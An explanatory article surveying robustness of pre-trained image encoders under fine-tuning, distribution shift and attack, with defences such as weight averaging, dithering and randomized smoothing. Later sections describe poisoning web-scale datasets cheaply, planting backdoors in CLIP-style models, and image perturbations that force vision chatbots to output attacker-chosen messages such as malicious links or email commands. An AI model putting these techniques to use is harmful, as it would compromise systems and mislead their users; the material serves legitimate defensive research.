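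In a small example, each input is a pair of numbers, and the correct output is twice their sum. The pre-trained encoder already computes the sum, giving both numbers a weight of 1, so the final layer only has to learn to multiply by 2. In the training data, however, the second number is always zero.

| Method | Final layer | Encoder weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
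| linear probe | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| full fine-tuning, final layer starts at 0 | 1.25 | 1.60 and 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

Full fine-tuning fits the training data by changing both layers at once. With very small steps, the square of the final weight minus the square of the encoder's first weight stays constant, here at −1. Their product reaches 2 when the final weight is about 1.25 and the encoder's first weight is about 1.60. The encoder's second weight doesn't change, so the output for (0, 1) is about 1.25 instead of 2. If a linear probe sets the final layer first, the training error is already zero and full fine-tuning changes nothing.

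The linear probe does better here because the pre-trained features are perfect. When the features contain errors, a linear probe on the frozen encoder may be unable to fit even the training data, whereas full fine-tuning can correct them. This explains why full fine-tuning can be better on familiar images and worse on new ones.

For the general two-layer case, Kumar and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning under distribution shift:

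$$\sqrt{L_{\text{shift}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min\big(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|_2\big)}{(1+\|w_\star\|_2)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

L_shift is the average squared error on shifted inputs. The factor σ_min(Σ) is large when those inputs vary in every direction, k is the number of features, and w_⋆ is the correct weights for the two layers combined. The cosine is above zero when every direction the features use lies at least partly outside the training data. The most important terms are φ, which measures how far the final layer's starting weights are from ideal, and ε, the error in the pre-trained features. The bound is uninformative if the starting weights are ideal, because φ is then zero, or if the features are poor, because ε is then large.

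The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early does not remove the problem. To reach the right answer on unfamiliar inputs, the final layer would have to come close to its ideal weights. But the encoder changes along with the final layer, so by then it would have distorted the features of familiar inputs.

### Training the final layer first

The obvious remedy is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole model. Kumar and colleagues compared this with using each method alone on ten natural shifts, with encoders that included CLIP. Nern and colleagues later tested it against attacks.

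| Test images | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| same kind as in training, average | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| shifted, average of ten | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| photographs, clip art and paintings, after training on sketches | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| satellite images of Africa and Europe, after training on North America | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
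| a close replica of CIFAR-10, after training on CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

Full fine-tuning beat the linear probe only on the CIFAR-10 replica and on ImageNetV2, where the new images closely resemble the training ones. It also did better when the team used an encoder with weaker features. Both results fit the theory. Even when the team used shifted test images to choose the best stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the linear probe.

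The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. On one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images 0.0167. Familiar images moved more, as predicted, but in the two-layer model the features of perpendicular inputs would not move at all. Training the final layer first made both distances about 20 times smaller, so it may help mainly by keeping the whole encoder close to its starting point.

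A poor starting classifier can't be the only cause of lost robustness. Wortsman and colleagues began full fine-tuning with an already accurate classifier, which CLIP's text encoder produced from the class names, and average accuracy under distribution shift still fell from 73.4% to 68.6%.

### Averaging the weights before and after

Their own remedy, WiSE-FT, needs no change to fine-tuning. The developer keeps a copy of the original weights θ₀, including the text-based classifier, fine-tunes the model to get new weights θ₁, and then averages the two:

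$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it runs as fast as either model.

If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' class scores. Suppose that, for a drawing of a lemon, the original model scores "lemon" 4 points above "tennis ball", while the fine-tuned model scores "tennis ball" 1 point above "lemon". Averaging them with α = 0.5 puts "lemon" ahead by 1.5. Averaging works well when the model that is right is also the more confident one, which was usually the case. The original model tended to have larger leads on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet.

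This explanation does not extend to full fine-tuning, because a network's output is not a linear function of all its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points typically produces a useless network. Averaging presumably works here because one network started from the other's weights, but why accuracy stays high at every point between the two sets of weights is an open question.

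Averaging the weights of the original and fully fine-tuned CLIP equally (α = 0.5) gave 86.8% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 76.9% on the five shifted collections. This was 0.6 points above the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and 8.3 points above it under shift, where it also beat the original CLIP by 3.5 points. On six other shifts, averaging improved on full fine-tuning by 1.7 points (a replica of CIFAR-10) to 23.2 points (video frames), and it lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by at most 0.3 points. The method also worked for a transformer pre-trained on the labels of Google's JFT images rather than on captions, though the best balance was closer to the fine-tuned weights.

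### Where did CLIP's robustness come from?

CLIP differed from earlier models in its images, its use of text and its loss function, so its robustness could have come from any of them. Models trained on captions were the first to do much better on new kinds of images than their ImageNet accuracy predicted, while the Instagram networks and Noisy Student did only slightly better than predicted. That comparison isn't a fair test of whether text helped, because those two had already trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP's own advantage on ImageNetV2 disappeared once it had a final layer trained on those labels.

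Fang and colleagues separated the effect of the text from the effect of the images by finding the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. They trained one set of models to match these photographs to their text, as CLIP does, and another to predict their class labels. At a given accuracy, the two sets were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with OpenAI's trained text encoder made the models more accurate, but no more robust at a given accuracy.

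They then tried the reverse, keeping the web images and removing most of the text. They took a network trained on 15 million Flickr images without captions and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

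Rewording the class descriptions in more than a hundred ways did not really improve robustness, and neither did training on ImageNet with other contrastive losses. Fang and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from the variety of the training images, and that text helps indirectly by making it possible to train on varied images without class labels. This is the strongest evidence on the question, but most of the models tested were far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause an open question.

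CLIP's robustness does not seem to come mainly from images in its large web collection that closely resemble the test sets. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes removing the training images that were more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are. CLIP models trained on the rest lost no significant accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models of equal accuracy.

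Near-copies therefore don't explain CLIP's robustness, but training on other images in the same style might. Removing the closest matches to a test sketch can leave many other sketches in the training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) compares CLIP models trained mostly on natural photographs with models also trained on other styles, sometimes excluding the test style. Training on varied styles improved results on the test style. This supports variety as an explanation for CLIP's robustness. It also means that "new kinds of images" may differ less from CLIP's training data than from ImageNet.

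The qualities that make a model robust before fine-tuning may not matter afterwards. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, fine-tuned many networks to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, then tested them on photographs from other cameras. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet were much more robust than those trained from scratch.

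The amount of pre-training data affected robustness most. As few as 25,000 images clearly helped, but 5,000 gave almost no benefit. Variety within each class made no difference, and pre-training on ImageNet's objects gave the same effective robustness as pre-training on its animals. Abstract fractal patterns also helped, though less than photographs.

Fine-tuned CLIP models fell on the same line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet, so on this task, 400 million image-text pairs gave no robustness beyond what the higher accuracy predicts. Fang and colleagues compared very different image sources and did not fine-tune CLIP, so their findings are compatible with this result. Most of this evidence comes from one task, and Ramanujan and colleagues note that on a satellite-image task, pre-training did not produce a separate line.

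### Do encoders trained on more data keep more robustness?

Hwang and colleagues built a benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, to compare encoders after fine-tuning. It uses eight variants of ImageNet: the five collections that Wortsman and colleagues used, two sets of photographs that software turned into cartoons and drawings, and the corrupted images of ImageNet-C. They fine-tune an encoder on one variant, measure how its accuracy changes on the other seven, and repeat this for each variant. The score is the average change.

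The table shows results for one size of vision transformer. All the models had already trained on ImageNet's labels. The last column adds the average change to the average accuracy before fine-tuning.

| First pre-training data | Accuracy before | Change | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with heavy augmentation | 42.7% | +1.3 | 44.0% |
| ImageNet-21K | 50.1% | −0.1 | 50.0% |
| ImageNet-21K, with heavy augmentation | 57.8% | −5.5 | 52.3% |
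| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 60.6% | −38.0 | 22.6% |
| LAION-2B (2 billion pairs) | 61.5% | −38.1 | 23.4% |

The encoders that began with the highest accuracy ended with the lowest. The amount of fine-tuning data matters more than whether it covers every class, and the losses were worst with only a few images per class. Some of the variants contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a model could lose accuracy by forgetting the others. But fine-tuning on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which cover every class, also lowered the LAION-2B model's accuracy on drawings by 32 points.

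Among CLIP models that shared a smaller architecture and had not trained on ImageNet's labels, the average loss grew from 7.3 points with 100 million LAION pairs to 23.8 with 400 million and 33.0 with 2 billion. Fine-tuning the 2-billion-pair model on photographs of cars reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 66.6% to 6.8%.

But these figures depend heavily on the training settings. The team used an optimiser and learning rate standard for ImageNet classifiers, while researchers usually fine-tune CLIP with a different optimiser, AdamW, and a learning rate 100 times smaller. With those settings, the LAION-2B model in the table lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1 and still fitted the fine-tuning images almost perfectly. It lost more than the models pre-trained on ImageNet's labels, whose accuracy changed by less than three points, but it started much higher and would end at about 57%, well above the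 model trained on ImageNet alone. The CLIP models that had not trained on ImageNet lost only 0.9 to 2.6 points. The benchmark is therefore a good reason to fine-tune such encoders gently, but little reason to avoid large pre-training sets.

The remedies also gave mixed results under the harsher settings. Training the final layer first barely helped the LAION-2B model, which still lost 37.1 points. Averaging the old and new weights equally reduced the loss to 21.6 points. Giving the old weights 90% of the total reduced it to 2.4, but the team chose that ratio using the test results. A linear probe lost only 2.0 points but learned the new images less well.

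The newest encoder in the benchmark is SigLIP 2, from 2025. Under the harsher settings it lost 25.7 points and the original SigLIP lost 21.3, compared with 37.4 for a CLIP transformer of the same size trained on LAION-2B. Both SigLIP models were trained on Google's WebLI, which is several times larger than LAION-2B, so dataset size alone does not determine the loss. A penalty on changing the weights that matter most to the original model cut SigLIP 2's loss to 3.1 points. The team did not test the SigLIP models under the gentler settings, and the benchmark does not include DINOv3 or Perception Encoder.

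## What do systems inherit from the pre-trained encoder inside them?

A system built on a pre-trained encoder inherits the encoder's weaknesses along with its abilities. An attacker with only the public encoder can prepare image changes that mislead many of the systems built on it, even after developers have fine-tuned the encoder. Systems can also inherit robustness. A chatbot with an adversarially pre-trained encoder withstands attacks that make the same chatbot fail when it uses ordinary CLIP. Developers who can't retrain an encoder can still protect it to some extent by processing images before they reach it.

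### One encoder, many targets

A white-box attacker needs the target model's weights, which a company can keep secret. But if the company started from a public encoder, anyone can download a closely related model.

An attack on a classifier with a frozen encoder works only by changing the encoder's features. A perturbation that changes them a lot is therefore likely to mislead any classifier that uses them, whether it sorts aircraft or pets, so the attacker doesn't need to know the classifier's task.

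In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) attacked 352 classifiers built from 21 public encoders. Attacks using a stand-in model, which the attacker had trained from the same encoder, worked almost as well as white-box attacks when the target's developer had trained only new final layers, but much less well after full fine-tuning. Attacks computed from the encoder alone were generally more effective than those using a stand-in. In a separate test with one encoder, having its weights helped the attacker at least as much, on average, as knowing exactly how the developer had trained the target.

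The team also reports that these attacks beat a strong black-box attack. That comparison means little, because they allowed the black-box attack only ten queries per image, and such attacks typically use 1,000 to 100,000.

In a harder test, Ban and Dong (*Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, 2022) computed a single fixed pattern for each encoder before any fine-tuning, then added it to every test image in ten tasks. They had noticed that full fine-tuning changes an encoder's early layers least. Those layers respond to edges and textures, which are similar in photographs of cars and birds, so they need little adjustment for a new task. A pattern that overwhelms the early layers of the public encoder will therefore usually overwhelm those of the fine-tuned one, and the later layers then receive damaged input.

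The table shows average error rates over the ten tasks. The pattern could change each brightness value by up to 0.05, or about 13/255. For comparison, the middle column shows the effect of brightening the whole image by 0.05.

| Encoder | Error with uniform brightening | Error with the prepared pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, self-supervised | 13.0% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised | 13.8% | 77.8% |
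| ViT-B, trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 12.5% | 95.3% |

The error rate for a CLIP ResNet-50 was 93.6%, but much cruder patterns also reached 89% on it, so that fine-tuned model seems to have been unusually fragile. Results also varied between tasks. With the ResNet-101, the error rate was 95% on pet breeds but only 11% on house numbers. All these figures slightly overestimate what an uninformed attacker could do, because Ban and Dong computed each pattern for four different lengths of time and reported the best result. The perturbation budget is also about three times the usual 4/255.

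A comparison with an older method supports the explanation about early layers. On the ResNet-101, a pattern aimed at the model's final prediction caused an error rate of 88% on ImageNet but only 44% on the new tasks. A basic version of Ban and Dong's pattern, aimed at the first layer, caused an error rate of 37% on ImageNet and 67% on the new tasks. The explanation may not hold for every encoder. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) suggests that self-supervised encoders are most vulnerable in their early layers, while encoders trained on labels are most vulnerable in their middle and late layers.

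Longer fine-tuning did not help. On one task with ten classes, accuracy under the pattern fell from 55.0% after five passes over the data to 29.0% after nineteen, while clean accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) reports that pre-trained models, once fine-tuned, were usually more accurate on clean images than models trained on the task alone, but less robust to attacks.

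Adversarial fine-tuning was much more effective, reducing the average error of Ban and Dong's ResNet-50 to 30.0%. The error was about the same for nearly every pattern they tried, weak or strong, so the patterns probably didn't cause most of the remaining errors. Robust pre-training followed by ordinary fine-tuning left the error at 68.9%, which fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning on clean images can erase robustness.

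### Combining several encoders

Adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy, and developers normally have to repeat it for every task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes ZePAD, a defence meant to avoid both problems by running three encoders side by side. Two are public encoders pre-trained with different self-supervised methods, so a perturbation made for one is less likely to fool the other. The developer adversarially fine-tunes both with a loss that also keeps the distances between attacked images' features similar to the distances between clean images' features. The developer trains the third encoder only on their own clean images.

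Each encoder has its own classifier, and the system gives more weight to the more confident ones. If m is the highest probability that a classifier assigns to any class, its confidence c and its weight W are

$$c_i = m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)},\qquad W_i=\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3}$$

Suppose the three classifiers' highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. Their confidences are then about 2.99, 0.81 and 0.50, so the first receives 70% of the weight. Lei and colleagues found that the clean-image encoder tends to be the most confident on ordinary pictures, and the adversarially tuned ones on attacked pictures.

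ZePAD outperformed earlier defences on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes. It scored 82.1% on clean images and 73.3% under attack, compared with 68.7% and 62.3% for the best earlier defence, from *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024). The attack came from *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) and had a budget of 10/255. Like Ban and Dong's, it requires no knowledge of the task.

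ZePAD also kept some of its robustness on datasets it wasn't tuned on. After adversarial tuning on CIFAR-10, its average accuracy under attack was 73.2% on STL10 and 59.5% on images of house numbers, compared with 52.0% and 13.1% for undefended encoders.

The gains in clean accuracy come mostly from the third encoder, which was trained on the developer's own images. In one test on animal photographs, the full system scored 91.7% on clean images. Without the third encoder it scored 84.5%, slightly below the undefended encoder's 85.0%.

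The robustness figures depend on what the attacker knows. In the main tests, the attacker had the public encoder and knew its pre-training data, but did not compute the perturbation against the finished system of three encoders. The paper adds white-box tests, which assume a stronger attacker, in an appendix. In the animal test, combining the encoders without any adversarial tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, although none of the three was robust by design. Much of that gain probably came from the attacker targeting only one of them. All the encoders were small ResNet-18s pre-trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a web-scale encoder.

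### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also interfere much earlier, by planting misleading examples in an encoder's training data, which is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is cheap to do with open web collections. LAION-400M, for instance, is a list of captions and web addresses from which each user downloads the images, so whoever now controls an address can change the image that later users receive. The paper estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 images.

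In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor in a model trained like CLIP by altering only 300 of 3 million image-text pairs, also 0.01%. The model behaved normally unless a picture contained a particular visual trigger, in which case it gave the answer the attacker had chosen.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues warned the maintainers of the affected collections and recommended publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each image. Users can then discard any image that has changed. Hashes don't help if an image was already malicious when the collectors found it, and users who rely on them will also discard images that a website has merely resized.

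Whether a backdoor survives adaptation seems to depend on how much of the encoder changes. In *BadEncoder* (2022), Jia, Liu and Gong planted a backdoor by modifying an encoder directly, and classifiers trained on its features for several tasks inherited it. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), Bansal and colleagues removed a backdoor from a poisoned CLIP image encoder by fine-tuning the whole encoder on clean, labelled images from a task. Further training on clean image-text pairs also greatly weakened the backdoor when the loss included separate objectives for images and for text.

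Backdoors may therefore be easier to remove than the general fragility that Ban and Dong exploited, which survived fine-tuning on clean images. But in these experiments, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has no simple way to check whether an encoder has a backdoor, or whether fine-tuning has removed it.

### Chatbots that answer questions about images

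LLaVA, an open chatbot, converts an image encoder's features into the same kind of input that its language model receives for words. Its standard training recipe keeps the encoder frozen throughout. If an attack changes the features that the encoder produces for a photograph, the language model's answers describe something that isn't in the photograph.

Wang and colleagues replaced LLaVA's CLIP encoder with ΔCLIP, their adversarially pre-trained version. They also used adversarial instruction tuning, in which the chatbot learns from example questions and answers while an attack changes each image to make the next word of the correct answer less likely. The model learns to produce that word anyway. The encoder also keeps learning at this stage, at a twentieth of the normal rate.

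The table compares these chatbots with versions that use TeCoA or FARE, the two methods for briefly fine-tuning CLIP against attacks. The caption score measures similarity to human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Encoder and tuning | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
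| TeCoA | 94.0 | 41.1 | 61.8% | 31.3% | 22.4% |
| FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| ΔCLIP, tuned against attacks at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| ΔCLIP, tuned against attacks at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

Changing the encoder had by far the largest effect. With ΔCLIP, the chatbot answered 59.6% of questions correctly under attack, about twice as many as with TeCoA or FARE, and its clean scores were close to or better than those with ordinary CLIP. As in the zero-shot tests, ΔCLIP has the advantage of being larger and trained on more data.

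Adversarial instruction tuning brought smaller gains. Tuning at 4/255 raised accuracy at that budget by 5.3 points, but each attacked score comes from only 500 images, so chance could move it by about four points either way. The 11.3-point gain at 8/255 from the stronger tuning is more convincing, though clean accuracy fell by about five points. This tuning also took much less compute than pre-training. The stronger version ran for a day and a half on 32 mid-range GPUs.

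When the team tried the same tuning on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the model failed completely. They take this as a sign that adversarial pre-training is important. Ngnawé and colleagues' results with classifiers suggest that raising the budget gradually might have prevented the failure.

**Forcing a chosen answer.** Some attackers want a chatbot to produce a particular message, such as false medical advice, a link to a malicious site or a command to send an email. Wang and colleagues tried to force six such messages, using ten images for each. At 4/255, the attack always succeeded against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and never against the robust versions. At 16/255, it succeeded 65.0% of the time with FARE, 26.7% with TeCoA and 3.3% with ΔCLIP after the stronger tuning. An irrelevant answer counts as a failed attack, so these rates make chatbots that ignore the picture look more robust than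 they are. The team found that the versions with TeCoA and FARE gave irrelevant answers more often.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) instead used the AdvXL encoders and trained LLaVA's other parts to work with them. They report that the resulting chatbot was about twice as robust in captioning and 1.5 times as robust in answering questions as with earlier methods. ΔCLIP's advantage over FARE in the table is similar, at 1.9 times for captions and 2.0 for questions. The two projects used different test images and averages, so these ratios don't show which encoder is better. Both projects found that the robustness from large-scale adversarial pre-training carries over to chatbots, and with AdvXL it did so even though the encoder finished its training as an ImageNet classifier.

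In the December 2025 tests in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Llama 3.2 Vision's advantage over LLaVA was clearest under larger perturbations. Neither chatbot had an adversarially trained encoder, so the difference is weak evidence about the effects of robust pre-training.

### Protecting an encoder that nobody can retrain

Retraining the encoder is often impractical. A company may use one frozen encoder for many products, or a chatbot's language model may depend on the exact encoder features it was trained on. The remaining option is to change the image before it reaches the encoder, to try to destroy the attack while keeping the content.

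*Dithering Defense* revives a technique from early digital printing. Dithering reduces each colour to a few brightness levels and compensates for the rounding errors in neighbouring pixels. With three levels, the permitted values are 0, 127.5 and 255. A red value of 120 becomes 127.5, which is 7.5 too high, so the algorithm lowers the neighbouring pixels it has not yet processed by a total of 7.5. If an attacker had raised the value to 123, it would still become 127.5, but the neighbours would fall by a total of 4.5, so the attacker's change would survive only scattered among them. A blur then smooths out the dots that dithering leaves.

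The next table shows how well a small, frozen DINOv2 classified photographs in 20 everyday categories after various treatments. The attacker could change each brightness value by up to 3/255 and used an attack designed to keep working when the image is altered.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attacker unaware of dithering | Attacker aware of dithering |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.9% | 0.4% | – |
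| JPEG compression | 94.6% | 2.8% | – |
| blur alone | 90.8% | 69.7% | 67.4% |
| three-level dithering | 91.7% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| three-level dithering and blur | 90.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% |
| adding and removing strong noise | 80.6% | 79.4% | – |

Blur alone provided most of the protection, and dithering added about ten points. The best combination was about as robust as using a diffusion model to remove noise from the image (last row), and it reduced clean accuracy far less.

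Dithering also helped PaliGemma, a chatbot built on a frozen SigLIP encoder. On questions that need more than a number or a yes or no, its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 32.7% under attack, and three-level dithering raised it to 62.2%. In an image-search test, larger DINOv2 encoders tolerated dithering better. The largest scored 88.9 under attack with three-level dithering, practically the same as its score on clean, undithered images. The attacker in that test did not know about the dithering.

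The tests with an informed attacker are valuable, but they may not be strong enough. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the informed attack rounded the image in some of its steps and then computed gradients as if it had not. It does not seem to have accounted for the blur. Blurring is smooth, so an attacker can easily include it in the gradient calculation, and doing so would probably push accuracy with blur alone far below 67.4%. A better-informed attack might therefore lower the 77.3% considerably too.

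### A guarantee that does not depend on the attack

Randomized smoothing avoids this uncertainty, because it comes with a proof. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change by an attacker is minor compared with the noise, so it can shift only a limited share of the votes. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common class has a probability of at least p, with p above one half, then no change can alter the answer if its Euclidean size is smaller than

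$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows as p approaches 1. R is called the certified radius.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and the model labels noisy copies of a photograph "737-300" at least 90% of the time. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the certified radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. No attacker can change the answer with a smaller perturbation, even one who knows the model, the defence and the value of σ.

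An ordinary encoder does badly on such noisy pictures. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues solved this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023) by passing each noisy copy through a ready-made diffusion model, which removes most of the noise before an ordinary classifier sees it. Neither network needs retraining. On ImageNet, the combination correctly classified 71% of images with a certified radius of at least 0.5, 14 points better than any earlier method.

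The guarantee covers only small changes. Shifting all 150,528 brightness values of a 224-pixel image by 4/255 produces a change of Euclidean size 6.1, almost ten times the radius in the example. A radius of 0.64 covers uniform shifts of only about 0.4/255, less than one brightness level. AdvXL's largest network did about as well against attacks four times the size of the radius in the ImageNet result, but its score comes from testing, so a stronger attack could lower it.

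Smoothing is also slow, because each noisy copy has to pass through both the diffusion model and the classifier. The system can only estimate p from a sample, so the radius depends on the number of copies. If all of 1,000 copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. Raising the radius to 1.90 takes 100,000 copies.

*Dithering Defense* uses a similar denoiser in its noise-removal treatment, but only tests it in practice and gives no certified radius. The formula for a certified radius also relies on counting votes for fixed classes. A chatbot can phrase the same correct answer in many ways, so certifying its replies would first require a rule for deciding which replies agree.
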